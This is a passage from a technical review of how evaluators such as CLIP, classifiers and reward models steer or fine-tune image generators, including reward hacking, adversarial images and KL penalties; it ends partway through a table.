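Ganz and Elad also tested how much of the improvement came from the robust evaluator. They used CLIPDraw, an earlier program that makes a drawing by adjusting a set of curves until CLIP rates it highly. They ran it on 100 prompts with ordinary and robust CLIP, then used two other CLIP models to pick each drawing's prompt from the 100. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

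| CLIP used for drawing | Augmentations | Correct, first judge | Correct, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 2% | 1% |
| Robust | no | 19% | 32% |
| Ordinary | yes | 31% | 70% |
| Robust | yes | 52% | 72% |

Without augmentations, ordinary CLIP produced drawings that it scored highly but the other two models did not. Its errors did not transfer, even between CLIP models. Making CLIP robust helped a lot, but adding augmentations to ordinary CLIP helped even more, although this changed only how the program searched for an image and left the evaluator the same.

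Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between ordinary and robust CLIP in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They started from a gray image and changed it until the model gave it nearly the same vector as a chosen photograph. Ordinary CLIP led to adversarial noise, while robust CLIP led to an image with the right content.

Croce and colleagues also compared the models with human judgment, which is stronger evidence than example images. In one test, people had chosen which of two images looked more like a third. An ordinary CLIP matched their choices 85.1% of the time, and the same model after robust training matched them 91.1% of the time. Robust training usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but here it brought the model's ratings closer to human judgment.

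### Training the evaluator on its own mistakes

Adversarial training teaches CLIP not to lower its rating of a good image because of a tiny change, but it does not directly teach CLIP to give bad images low ratings. A search that starts from noise passes through many bad images.

Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, added a loss for this purpose. During training, they produced an image for each caption by following the model's own gradient from random noise for 50 steps. They trained the model to rate these images below real photographs with the same captions, so images that exploited the model's flaws became training examples. The table shows results on COCO captions for networks of the same size.

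| Training of CLIP | Augmentations | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | no | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| Adversarial | yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| Adversarial, plus the new loss | no | 26.7 | 31.7 |

The new loss improved FID more than augmentations did, although augmentations gave a higher CLIP score. Ganz and Elad attribute this to unrealistic images that match the text very well. Of their new models, the one with the highest CLIP score (34.5) had the worst FID (68.3). That model was a ViT-B/32, the same CLIP architecture used to compute the score, so its score was probably inflated.

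Both losses were necessary. In a short training run, the new loss alone produced no meaningful images, and adversarial training alone produced meaningful but unrealistic ones. *Your Classifier Can Do More* also describes two training methods with complementary effects, in image classifiers. Adversarial training brought the implied densities of clean and attacked images closer together, and joint energy-based training did the same for real and generated images.

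Ganz and Elad also tested whether the retrained model's ratings were harder to inflate. Ordinary CLIP's average rating of the match between image and caption was 0.303 for successfully edited photographs and 0.203 for random noise. An attack that changed each color value of the noise by at most 2 out of 255 raised its rating to 0.304, as high as the photographs'. Attacking the retrained model raised its rating of noise only from 0.091 to 0.096, compared with 0.202 for the photographs. The retrained model's main weakness as an image source was that images for the same prompt looked much alike.

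### Ordinary CLIP at many resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, left CLIP as it was and changed how the search represents the image. A normal search adjusts each pixel separately. Theirs builds the image as a sum of layers of different sizes:

image = ½ + ½ · tanh(Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ)).

Each layer Pᵣ is an image of r by r pixels, enlarged to 224 by 224, and r runs from 1 to 224. The tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The method adjusts all the layers at once to raise CLIP's rating of how well the image matches a prompt. It takes only 100 steps and averages the gradient over 32 copies of the image with random shifts and noise.

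This changes how fast different patterns grow, but it doesn't rule out any image, because the finest layer could produce an adversarial pattern by itself. Take a row of four pixels with layers of one, two and four values, and suppose the gradient is +1 at every pixel. The one-value layer receives the sum of all four gradients, so it adds 4 to every pixel. The two-value layer adds 2 and the four-value layer adds 1, for a total of 7. If the gradient instead alternates +1, −1, +1, −1, its values cancel in the two coarser layers, and each pixel changes by only 1. The search therefore builds the broad pattern seven times as fast as the fine one.

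The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for a full image. A layer of size r amplifies the patterns it can represent by about (224/r)², and it can represent patterns with up to r/2 cycles across the image. Adding up the layers that can represent a pattern with f cycles gives

Σ (224/r)² over r ≥ 2f ≈ 224²/(2f).

The strength of a pattern is then proportional to 1/f, and its power, the square of its strength, to 1/f². Fort and Whitaker found this 1/f² spectrum in their images and point out that natural photographs have it too. But by this estimate, even a gradient of pure noise would produce it, so the spectrum is weak evidence of what CLIP has learned. The content of the images is better evidence, because the method can produce recognizable volcanic eruptions even though the layers contain no information about what a volcano looks like.

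Fort and Whitaker tested their method with parts removed. Searching over single pixels gave typical adversarial noise. Adding shifts, random noise and two more CLIP models gave some structure, but the picture became coherent only when they also added the layers. The full method needed only one CLIP model, though some models worked badly for no obvious reason.

They report no FID and no survey, so the evidence that the images look natural is a set of selected examples. They also acknowledge having no complete theory of why the layers prevent adversarial patterns.

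### Why the search space matters

In the earlier example of the linear cat classifier, changing each pixel by 0.01 raised the log-odds by 5 and the probability from 12% to 95%. If the signs of the weights are random and the search can only change blocks of 10 by 10 pixels together, most of the weights within a block cancel. The best change of the same size then raises the log-odds by only about 0.4 and the probability to 17%. The search can no longer use most of the classifier's fragile patterns, even though the classifier is the same. The restriction would not weaken a real feature that covers whole blocks, such as a large dark shape.

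Researchers who visualize what neural networks respond to have used similar restrictions. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes an image by its frequencies instead of its pixels, which suppresses fine adversarial noise. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) goes further by fixing the strength of every frequency at a value typical of natural images, so the search can change only the phases, which determine where the patterns lie.

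A tighter restriction isn't always better. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) compared these two approaches for modifying existing photographs and found that fixing the strengths gave slightly noisier images with less contrast.

A diffusion model restricts the search much more than any of these methods, because it pulls the image towards plausible pictures at every step. That probably explains why a robust guide only lowered Kawar and colleagues' FID from 2.97 to 2.85. Without a generator, changes to the evaluator or the search moved FID by tens of points. These results come from different datasets, so only the difference in scale is informative.

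### Errors that a better search leaves in place

Restricting fine patterns does not prevent large, visible mistakes. CLIP gives high ratings to images that contain the words of the prompt, so a search can raise the rating by writing those words in the image. Ganz and Elad's robust CLIP produced a picture of a festival with lettering that resembled "fiesta". Fort and Whitaker discouraged such writing by also pushing their images away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition".

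In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) found that their images generally matched the meaning of the prompts, but some were sexually explicit even for harmless prompts such as "a beautiful landscape". The search had apparently found real associations in CLIP that users would not want in the image.

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the layered search. They used it on Gemma 3, a model that processes both images and text, to make images whose internal representation matched that of a word. They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the search, what each image showed.

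When GPT-5 was told the category, it recognized more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons made from the model's first layer, though guessing among the four seasons would be right about a quarter of the time. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognized only animals. Some images contained written words instead of the object.

Wybitul and colleagues also warn that people would not easily recognize many of the images that GPT-5 recognized. The method may do better with CLIP, because matching an internal layer is harder than raising a final rating. But the result shows that an image can carry information between networks and still look wrong to a person.

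## Steering a frozen generator with off-the-shelf evaluators

Noise-trained and robust guides must be trained for guidance, while many good classifiers, CLIP models and reward models are free to download. But these off-the-shelf evaluators were usually trained only on clean images. To steer a generator with one of them without changing either network, researchers need a way to rate an image that is still mostly noise.

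### Rating a predicted clean image

The usual solution relies on the generator. At every step, its noise estimate implies a guess at the clean image:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t))/√ᾱₜ.

The sampler gives x̂₀ to the evaluator, computes the gradient of the rating with respect to xₜ, and moves xₜ along it. The gradient passes back through the evaluator and then the generator, because the generator computes x̂₀ from xₜ. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes when this works and when it fails.

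The method approximates the exact guidance term, which for a rating r is the gradient of log E[exp(r(x₀)) | xₜ]. The expectation is over every clean image x₀ that could have led to xₜ. Calculating it takes a lot of compute, so the sampler applies r to the average of those images instead. Early in sampling, xₜ may fit a dog facing left and a dog facing right equally well. The average image is then a blur of both, which an evaluator trained on photographs can't rate reliably.

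The approximation can even create a push where there should be none. Suppose one pixel of the clean image is either 1 (with probability 0.6) or −1 (with probability 0.4), and the rating is the square of its value. Both outcomes have a rating of 1, so exact guidance would leave the pixel alone. But the predicted value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which has a rating of only 0.04, so the sampler pushes the pixel towards 1.

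Passing the gradient through the generator also filters it. For an ideal generator, the gradient that reaches xₜ is

(√ᾱₜ/(1 − ᾱₜ)) · Cov[x₀|xₜ] · ∇r(x̂₀),

where Cov[x₀|xₜ] is the covariance of the possible clean images. This covariance is zero in any direction in which they all agree. If they all have a smooth sky, for example, the filter removes speckle that the evaluator would like to add there. It can't remove everything fragile, though. Ilyas and colleagues found that some adversarial changes carry features of real photographs, and an ideal generator would let such features through.

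*REPA-G* (Sereyjol-Garros, Kirby and colleagues, 2026) avoids the blurry prediction by rating the generator's own internal features, which come directly from the noisy image, and steering them towards those of a reference picture. The generator must have been trained to align its features with those of DINOv2. In a generator without this alignment, guidance worsened FID from 45.02 to 71.35. That generator's features did not group images by meaning, so matching them was a poor goal.

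### Low loss without the right content

Shen and colleagues used ResNet-50 to guide an ImageNet generator towards the class "indigo bird", treating a lower classifier loss as a better rating. The loss fluctuated while the noise was strong, then dropped quickly. It also reached a low level in a run that failed to produce the intended class. Dhariwal and Nichol's guidance failed in a similar way at a guidance scale of s = 1, producing unconvincing corgis.

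To study the gradients without the diffusion model's influence, Shen and colleagues started from images with random backgrounds and followed only each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps. They used the classes "cock" and "goldfinch".

- An adversarially robust classifier and a classifier trained on noisy images both produced pictures that resembled the target bird.
- An off-the-shelf ResNet-50 produced nothing recognizable.
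- The same ResNet-50 produced the bird's color and shape when they averaged its gradient over ten randomly altered copies of the image.

This is direct evidence that noise training alone can make a classifier's gradient useful, as Kaur and colleagues' smoothing experiments had suggested. The test was small, with only two classes, and the researchers judged the pictures only by eye. The noise-trained classifier also had an advantage, because it takes the noise level as an input and Shen and colleagues lowered that input from its maximum to zero over the 1,000 steps. This may have made broad shapes form before details, which can improve the result by itself, as Fort and Whitaker's layered search showed.

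Their explanation is that noise makes a classifier smoother. They prove that if a loss never exceeds C in size, its average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes by at most

C · √(2/π)/σ

per unit of distance, however jagged the original loss was. With C = 10, the limit is about 8 when σ = 1 and about 800 when σ = 0.01, so the protection nearly disappears as sampling ends. The proposition also concerns an exact average, whereas a classifier trained on noisy images only approximates the right probabilities, and Sahu and colleagues' ripple shows how little that guarantees about its gradient. The pictures are therefore better evidence than the proof.

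Averaging over noisy copies of x̂₀ could smooth an off-the-shelf classifier, but images have so many dimensions that this would take an impractical number of copies. Shen and colleagues instead average the gradient over augmented copies, which they make by shifting, resizing or recoloring x̂₀ or cutting pieces out of it. These changes have far fewer dimensions than pixel noise, so a few copies are enough. Ganz and Elad had already used augmentations with CLIP.

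They combined this with a step size that adapts to the gradient, and added both to the existing method FreeDoM. When they guided a face generator with sketches, the average distance between the requested sketch and the sketch of the result fell from 34.21 to 30.41, and FID fell from 52.18 to 41.26. On ImageNet, they guided with one CLIP model and scored the images with a larger one, and the CLIP score rose from 25.9 to 27.7. However, the GLIDE study showed that a second CLIP model is not a reliable check. The FID result for faces is more convincing, because a sketch extractor has less in common with Inception, the network used to compute FID, than two CLIP models have with each other. Neither result separates the effect of the alterations from that of the step size.

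Some failures had causes other than adversarial gradients. When the unguided generator mostly made faces turned to the right, FreeDoM could not turn them to the left in 50 steps because the guidance took effect too slowly. The adaptive step size fixed this. No method could reliably follow prompts with phrases such as "left to" or "below", which Shen and colleagues attribute to CLIP. They also guided a generator of human movements with a simple formula for the distance to a target and to obstacles. They left out the random alterations here because the formula is not a neural network and adversarial gradients were not an obvious problem.

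### When an off-the-shelf classifier beats a trained one

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) reached a more favorable conclusion about the same kind of evaluator in *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*. They used ordinary ResNet classifiers to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's generator for 128-pixel ImageNet images, and compared them with Dhariwal and Nichol's own classifier, which takes more than 200 GPU-hours to train on noisy images.

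They chose their settings with calibration in mind. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the labels it assigns with 80% confidence are right. The ResNet was better calibrated than the noise-trained classifier for most of the 250 sampling steps and worse only in the last 50, when little noise remained. The table shows how FID, measured on 10,000 images, changed as they adapted the ResNet.

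| Guide | FID |
|---|---|
| Noise-trained classifier | 8.27 |
| ResNet, rating the noisy image | 8.61 |
| ResNet, rating the predicted clean image | 7.17 |
| The same, with smoother activation functions | 6.61 |
| ResNet with all the changes | 5.19 |

Rating the predicted clean image helped, even though early predictions are blurry. The smoother activation functions replace the network's sharp corners with curves. This fits Sahu and colleagues' result that good probabilities guarantee good gradients only if the classifier is smooth. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result.

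Calibration is probably only part of the explanation. Three of the paper's tables list different calibration errors (0.28, 0.34 and 0.35) for what appears to be the same ResNet set-up, with an FID of 7.17, so differences of that size between guides are hard to interpret.

One of the other changes reopens a loophole that classifier guidance normally avoids. Ma and colleagues replaced log p(y|x) with

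f_y(x) − log Σⱼ exp(τ · fⱼ(x)),

where the f's are the logits, and lowered τ from 1 to 0.5. FID improved from 6.20 to 5.27. The arbitrary function g that Srinivas and Fleuret added to every logit cancels from the guidance gradient at τ = 1. At τ = 0.5, half of its gradient remains, so the sampler follows something that the classifier's training did not determine. It worked with these ResNets, perhaps because their implied densities happened to be useful. It may also have worked because the new gradient does not fade as the classifier becomes confident. Either way, there is no guarantee that it would work with another classifier.

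In the full test, with 50,000 images, FID was 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with the noise-trained classifier, 2.43 with CFG, 2.36 with ResNet-50 and 2.19 with the larger ResNet-101. Kawar and colleagues' robust guide had reached 2.85 with the same generator. The gap between ResNet-50 and the noise-trained classifier is much smaller here than in the table, so the table's settings probably didn't suit the noise-trained classifier.

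The tasks were different, so these results don't necessarily contradict Shen and colleagues'. Ma and colleagues' generator already received the class label, so it would have produced roughly the right object without guidance, and the classifier only had to refine it. In Shen and colleagues' ImageNet test with text prompts, the generator had no label, so the evaluator's guidance had to determine what the picture showed, and an unreliable gradient does more damage in that role.

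FID may also overstate the gain from the ResNets, because much of the false gain in Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' selection test carried over from Inception to ResNet-50. Distances computed with CLIP or DINOv2 would be a better test. But Ma and colleagues found that adding ResNet-101 to CFG in another generator, DiT, lowered FID from 2.27 to 2.12, while precision fell slightly and recall rose from 0.57 to 0.59. An attack that only raised the classifier's confidence is unlikely to increase variety, so at least some of that gain is probably real.

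### The reward-tilted target

With a reward model in place of a classifier, the usual goal is to sample from

p*(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

where p is the generator's distribution, r is the rating, and a smaller β means a stronger push. Classifier guidance is the special case r(x) = log p(y|x) with β = 1/s.

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, start from a trade-off. They look for the distribution q that maximizes the average rating minus a penalty for moving away from the generator, E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ p), where KL measures how far q is from p. Writing Z for the constant that makes p* sum to 1, this equals

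−β · KL(q ‖ p*) + β · log Z.

Only the first term depends on q, and it is highest when q = p*. The tilted distribution is therefore the best compromise between a high rating and closeness to the generator.

However, the tilted distribution p* is the best compromise for the evaluator's rating, including its errors. If the evaluator overrates an image by 0.5 and β is 0.1, p* gives that image e⁵, or about 148, times the weight it should have relative to correctly rated images. The generator's distribution protects against this only if it makes such images rare enough. Otherwise, even a perfect sampler for p* can produce many overrated images.

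Sampling from p* is also difficult. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that the rating applies only to the finished image, while the sampler must make decisions at every noise level. Rating a single image predicted from the noisy one introduces bias, and finishing several images from each noisy one takes a lot of computation and gives high-variance estimates. Existing methods follow the gradient of the predicted image's rating, optimize the starting noise, or select among candidates.

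Gradient steps tend to fall short of the target. When Kim and colleagues tested them on simple two-dimensional distributions, the samples had low ratings because the predictions of clean data were too inaccurate. Such a sampler can look safe because it barely raises the rating, which gives it little chance to exploit the evaluator's errors.

### Optimizing the starting noise

Noise optimization avoids the blurry predictions. It runs the whole sampler, rates the finished image, sends the gradient back through every step to the starting noise, updates the noise, and repeats. This is slow, and *HyperAlign* (2026) reports that gradient-based optimization of a single image takes several minutes or more with large modern generators.

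Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, show that this kind of search can raise the score while losing what the prompt asked for. They tested direct noise optimization (DNO), a version that limits how unusual the noise can become. When DNO optimized the aesthetic rating for the prompt "generate an image of a fly", the result scored highly but contained no fly. When the reward was darkness, DNO made nearly black images and lost the white cat that one of the prompts asked for.

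Zhai and colleagues argue that limits on the noise are not enough, because noise that is close to the original can still lead to a very different image. Their proof uses a toy generator that repeats xₜ₋₁ = θxₜ + ε, where ε is fresh noise with variance σ² and |θ| > 1. For two starting points z₁ and z₂, and many steps, the KL divergence between the resulting distributions is close to

(θ² − 1)/(2σ²) · (z₁ − z₂)².

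With σ = 1 and starting points 0.1 apart, this is 0.015 for θ = 2 but about 50 for θ = 100. For any one generator, though, closer starting points give closer distributions. The proof shows only that no single limit works for every generator.

A stronger reason is the number of dimensions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on a latent image of 16,384 numbers, and Zhai and colleagues optimized the noise at all 100 sampling steps, about 1.6 million numbers in all. Shifting each number by only 0.01, with signs chosen by the gradient, moves the noise 0.01 × √1,600,000, or about 13, standard deviations in the direction the evaluator favors. Random noise would essentially never reach that point, even though each number looks ordinary by itself. Adversarial examples rely on the same arithmetic, with pixels in place of noise. It may also explain why DNO's aesthetic ratings kept rising when Zhai and colleagues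 used more sampling steps, since every step adds noise to optimize.

Their own method, MIRA, adds a penalty for changing the distribution of the images themselves. An exact KL divergence would be too expensive, so they use

β · Σₜ σₜ² · (‖s(xₜ|z₀)‖² − ‖s(xₜ|z)‖²),

where s is the generator's score, z₀ the original noise and z the optimized noise. This can be negative, which a true KL divergence can't, and they acknowledge that they haven't established how tight the approximation is. But a separate measure of distance from the generator's usual images also favored MIRA, at 0.063 compared with 0.281 for DNO.

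The table shows their results for 45 animal prompts with the aesthetic predictor as the reward. "Best of 50" generates 50 images and keeps the one with the highest rating. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can judge images, made the comparisons in the last column.

| Method | Minutes per image | Aesthetic rating | CLIP score | Preferred to unguided image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.04 | 5.37 | – | – |
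| Best of 50 | 1.64 | 6.11 | 24.07 | 56% |
| DNO | 5 | 9.04 | 22.96 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5 | 5.65 | 25.96 | 60% |

DNO raised the rating by far the most, but GPT-4o and people both chose its images least often. In a study with 100 volunteers, MIRA's images won 80.3% of comparisons with DNO's despite having a much lower rating, which makes this one of the clearest cases of reward hacking in image generation.

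The evidence that MIRA itself improves images is weaker. It raised the aesthetic rating by only 0.28, while best of 50 raised it more in a third of the time. Its 60% win rate on 45 prompts amounts to 27 wins, which could be chance. GPT-4o was also told to avoid vivid colors, strong sharpening and unrealistic images, which favors a method that changes little. With the newer generator Stable Diffusion XL and HPS v2 as the reward, MIRA's lead over DNO among human voters shrank, to 55.75% of the votes.

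### Selecting among candidates

Best of 50 needs no gradient, so the evaluator doesn't have to be differentiable. It also limits reward hacking. If a kind of image appears with probability q in one draw, the chance that it appears anywhere in N draws is at most Nq. Choosing the best of 50 therefore can't make any kind of image more than 50 times as common. A flaw that the generator produces once in a million images would appear in at most one in 20,000 selected images. Optimizing the noise has no such limit, and can reach images that random draws would practically never produce.

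The same limit applies to good images. If only one image in a million fits an unusual request, 50 draws will almost certainly miss it. Some methods therefore select repeatedly during sampling instead of once at the end. Kim and colleagues' version, diffusion alignment as sampling (DAS), works as follows:

1. Keep several noisy images, and propose a next step for each, using the gradient of the predicted image's rating.
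2. Rate the clean image predicted from each proposal.
3. Compute how likely the generator would have been to take that step without guidance.
4. Give each proposal a weight that rises with its improvement in rating and falls if the gradient pushed it somewhere the generator would rarely go.
5. Draw the next set of images in proportion to the weights, and repeat.

If the guided proposal is ten times as likely as the generator to reach some point, candidates at that point get a tenth of the weight they would otherwise have had. They therefore survive only if their ratings have improved enough. DAS also gives the rating almost no influence at first and increases it gradually, because the early predictions are the least reliable.

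DAS still uses gradients to propose candidates, but the weights correct for the bias this introduces. Its samples provably approach the tilted distribution as the number of candidates grows. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) notes that methods of this kind are exact only with infinitely many candidates and exact estimates of each candidate's future rating, and a real sampler has neither.

Kim and colleagues tested DAS on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by optimizing either the aesthetic predictor or PickScore, then rated the images with two evaluators the sampler had not used, HPS v2 and ImageReward. Ratings from the optimized evaluator were similar to or better than those of two methods that change the generator's weights, while the held-out ratings and the variety of the images stayed about as high as with ordinary gradient guidance. Zhai and colleagues compared DAS with MIRA at equal running time,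 using GPT-4o as the judge. DAS won on 62% of prompts when the reward was aesthetic, but MIRA won on 78% when the reward was darkness and 80% when it was brightness.

Held-out evaluators are most informative when their ratings fall, because this shows that the sampler has exploited something specific to the evaluator it targets. Steady ratings are weaker evidence. HPS v2 and ImageReward are biased towards saturated colors, so their ratings could easily rise when an image has stronger colors but is no better. HPS v2 is also too similar to PickScore to be an independent check on it.

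### Realistic images with wrong ratings

All three approaches rely on the generator to keep images plausible. This rules out static and many broken images, but a plausible image can still get the wrong rating.

*NatADiff* (Collins, French et al., 2025) suggests why guidance from an ordinary classifier can fail even with a good generator. Adversarial examples often lie extremely close to natural images. A sampler can therefore produce a realistic picture of one thing with an invisible change that makes the classifier label it as another. The generator does little to correct the change, because the picture still looks natural.

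Collins and colleagues also studied errors that don't depend on invisible changes to an image. A classifier may learn to recognize sharks partly by the ocean around them, and then mislabel a photograph of a shark lying on sand. To produce such errors deliberately, they steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards pictures of one class that contained features of a similar class. The table shows how often classifiers failed to give the intended label when ResNet-50 guided the generator. The column for other classifiers averages the results of eight networks, and FID is the distance from ImageNet's validation photographs.

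| Images | Errors, ResNet-50 | Errors, other classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | 58.0 |
| Photographs with a standard pixel attack | 99.4% | 7.3% | – |
| Generated, misleading classifier gradient only | 99.9% | 38.9% | 50.2 |
| Generated, with features of a similar class | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 |

The pixel attack barely affected the other classifiers, so checking the images with a second network would have revealed it. The images with mixed features also misled most of the other networks, even though they had a slightly better FID than the real photographs. Adversarial training against tiny changes does not help when the misleading feature is large and visible. Two of the eight classifiers had been trained this way, and they were wrong 65% and 67% of the time.

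These error rates probably overstate the true effect. An answer counts as wrong if it differs from the class in the prompt, but Stable Diffusion does not always draw that class, and a picture with features of two classes may not have a single correct label. When the guide was a very different network, a large vision transformer, the other classifiers still got gradient-only images wrong 36% of the time. The rate hardly depended on the guide, which suggests that many of these images were poor examples of their class. Collins and colleagues also report that when the transformer guided images toward random classes, some had visible artifacts, which inflated the error rate.

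Despite these reservations, the results show that several evaluators can give a realistic image the same wrong rating because they learned the same misleading cues from similar data. Mannering and colleagues' test with the prompt for an unattractive face shows the equivalent mistake in a preference model, which a check for realism alone would also have missed.

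## Fine-tuning image generators on learned rewards

When an evaluator steers a frozen generator, the generator still pulls every image towards pictures like those in its training data. Fine-tuning instead changes the generator's weights until its samples get high ratings without guidance. The finished generator doesn't need the evaluator at sampling time, so producing an image takes less compute than it does with guidance. But fine-tuning also changes the network that kept the images plausible, so they can become less plausible as training continues.

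### Learning a rating from pairwise choices

Reward models for this purpose usually learn from pairs of images made for the same prompt. PickScore does this with the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts preferences only from the difference between the two images' ratings. A lead of 1 gives an image a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes the same formula as standard for language models. Training raises the chosen image's rating and lowers the other's in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the rejected image, so the model learns very little from pairs it already ranks correctly with confidence.

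Adding 5 to every rating for "a red car" would change no predictions, so ratings for different prompts have no guaranteed common scale. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest rating varied by prompt.

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the older Thurstone model, which treats each judgment as the true rating plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The probability that the first image is preferred is then Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(2σ²)). The paper's reward model rates noisy latent images, and σ² grows with the amount of diffusion noise in the image. With the paper's settings, if one image's rating is 0.2 higher, the model predicts a 92% chance that it is preferred when both images are clean, but only 58% when the diffusion noise has a standard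 deviation of 0.5.

Averaged over four test sets, their model's choice of image matched people's preference 71.5% of the time. The figure was 65.3% for ImageReward, 69.5% for PickScore, and 74.8% for HPSv3, a larger model built on a vision-language model. Some of the errors reflect disagreement between people, but a generator trained on any of these models still gets many wrong signals.

### Sending the reward's gradient through sampling

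If the reward model is differentiable, its gradient can pass from the image back into the generator's weights. Reward feedback learning (ReFL), introduced with ImageReward, runs most of the sampling steps without tracking gradients. It then predicts the clean image from a late noisy one, scores the prediction with the reward model, and updates the weights to raise the score. In Liu and colleagues' version, the prediction is made between steps 30 and 39 of 40, when it is no longer blurry. ReFL's full objective, given in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), also includes the ordinary denoising loss.

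*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced DRaFT, which always rates the finished image. Passing the gradient back through every sampling step would take a lot of memory, so DRaFT-K passes it through only the last K steps. *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) reports that using only one step makes training much more sample-efficient. The DRaFT-LV variant averages out some of the gradient noise and trains about twice as fast as ReFL.

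The shortcut may affect what the generator learns. By the last step, the composition is already fixed, so the gradient mostly contains information about how to change fine detail. The generator uses the same weights in earlier steps, so training can still change the composition, but only as a side effect.

### Learning from ratings alone

Reinforcement learning needs only the rating itself. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known early method, DDPO, in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. It treats each denoising step as a random choice. The sampler draws xₜ₋₁ from a Gaussian whose mean comes from the generator, so the probability of each draw is known. The gradient of the average rating is then

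E[ r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, c) ],

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. Suppose the mean for one pixel is 0.50, the sampler happens to draw 0.58, and the finished image gets an above-average rating. The update then moves the mean up a little, so that similar draws become more likely. Over many images, the accidents that had nothing to do with the rating cancel out.

The rating needs no gradient, so it can come from an object detector or from a program that reads the text in an image. *Advantage Weighted Matching* points out that ReFL and DRaFT can't use such rewards.

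Flow-GRPO extends this to flow-matching generators. It makes a group of images for each prompt and compares each rating with the others in its group, so an arbitrary offset shared by all of a prompt's ratings has no effect. Flow-matching samplers are normally deterministic, so the method adds noise to some steps to give the model random choices to learn from. Liu and colleagues used a faster version that trains only the first three steps, with 18 images for each of 32 prompts per update.

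### What a KL penalty can do

A common safeguard is to penalize the generator for moving away from its original distribution. Training then maximizes

E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref),

where p_θ is the generator in training and p_ref is a frozen copy of the original. Kim and colleagues used the same trade-off to steer a frozen generator, and the ideal result is again the tilted distribution p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(x, c)/β). For samplers with Gaussian steps, a program can compute the penalty step by step. If the two generators predict means μ and μ_ref and use the same variance σₜ², the penalty for one step is ‖μ − μ_ref‖²/(2σₜ²).

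The protection can fail abruptly as β falls. Suppose the original generator produces some kind of flawed image once in a million samples, and the evaluator scores it 1 point above everything else. At β = 0.1, the tilted distribution makes these images e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as common relative to the rest, so they make up about 2% of samples. At β = 0.05, the factor is e²⁰ and they make up 99.8%. A penalty that looks safe in one run may therefore give almost no protection if β is halved or the evaluator's error doubles.

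Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that the penalty mainly slows training. When runs with and without it reached similar ratings, the images showed similar reward hacking. Their comparison is qualitative. A strong enough penalty can keep a run from reaching those ratings, but the run then also misses any real improvement the higher ratings would have brought.

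A KL penalty can have little effect on how far the trained reward rises. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) lists results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after Flow-GRPO training on PickScore. The average PickScore rating rose from 22.34 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it. The average ImageReward rating, which was not used in training, rose from 0.87 to 1.24 without the penalty and to 1.28 with it. Averages like these can hide flaws in the images. The same paper found that, with another training method, a KL penalty that adapts during training led to fewer blank white backgrounds while the ratings stayed high.

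### Early failures

Failures appeared in the first experiments. When Black and colleagues rewarded images for being hard to compress, fine-tuning with DDPO eventually produced high-frequency noise with no recognizable content. When they asked for a certain number of animals and had a vision-language model judge the images, the generator learned to add text resembling the number to the picture. Written words in an image can also mislead CLIP.

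A generator trained with DRaFT to score well on the aesthetic predictor ended up producing very similar images, all with high ratings. DRaFT's developers saw reward hacking as a sign of flaws in the reward, but *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) attributes it to the goal of maximizing the average reward.

Part of this dispute is about terminology, because that paper uses "reward hacking" to mean that a generator produces only a few kinds of image. The average rating is highest when every sample is the top-rated image, so maximizing it without a penalty can destroy variety even if the reward is perfect. Each image would still be excellent in that case, since a bad image can get a high rating only if the evaluator makes an error.

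### Are reward gradients to blame?

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) suggested that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward model's gradient. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with five methods, using the same 1.5 million prompts for each. Their own method resembles DDPO but adds the ordinary denoising loss to limit over-optimization. "Reward-weighted" training gives more weight to highly rated images from the original generator, while RAFT repeatedly retrains the generator on its own best-rated images.

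| Training | Uses reward gradient | ImageReward | Aesthetic rating | Rank by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
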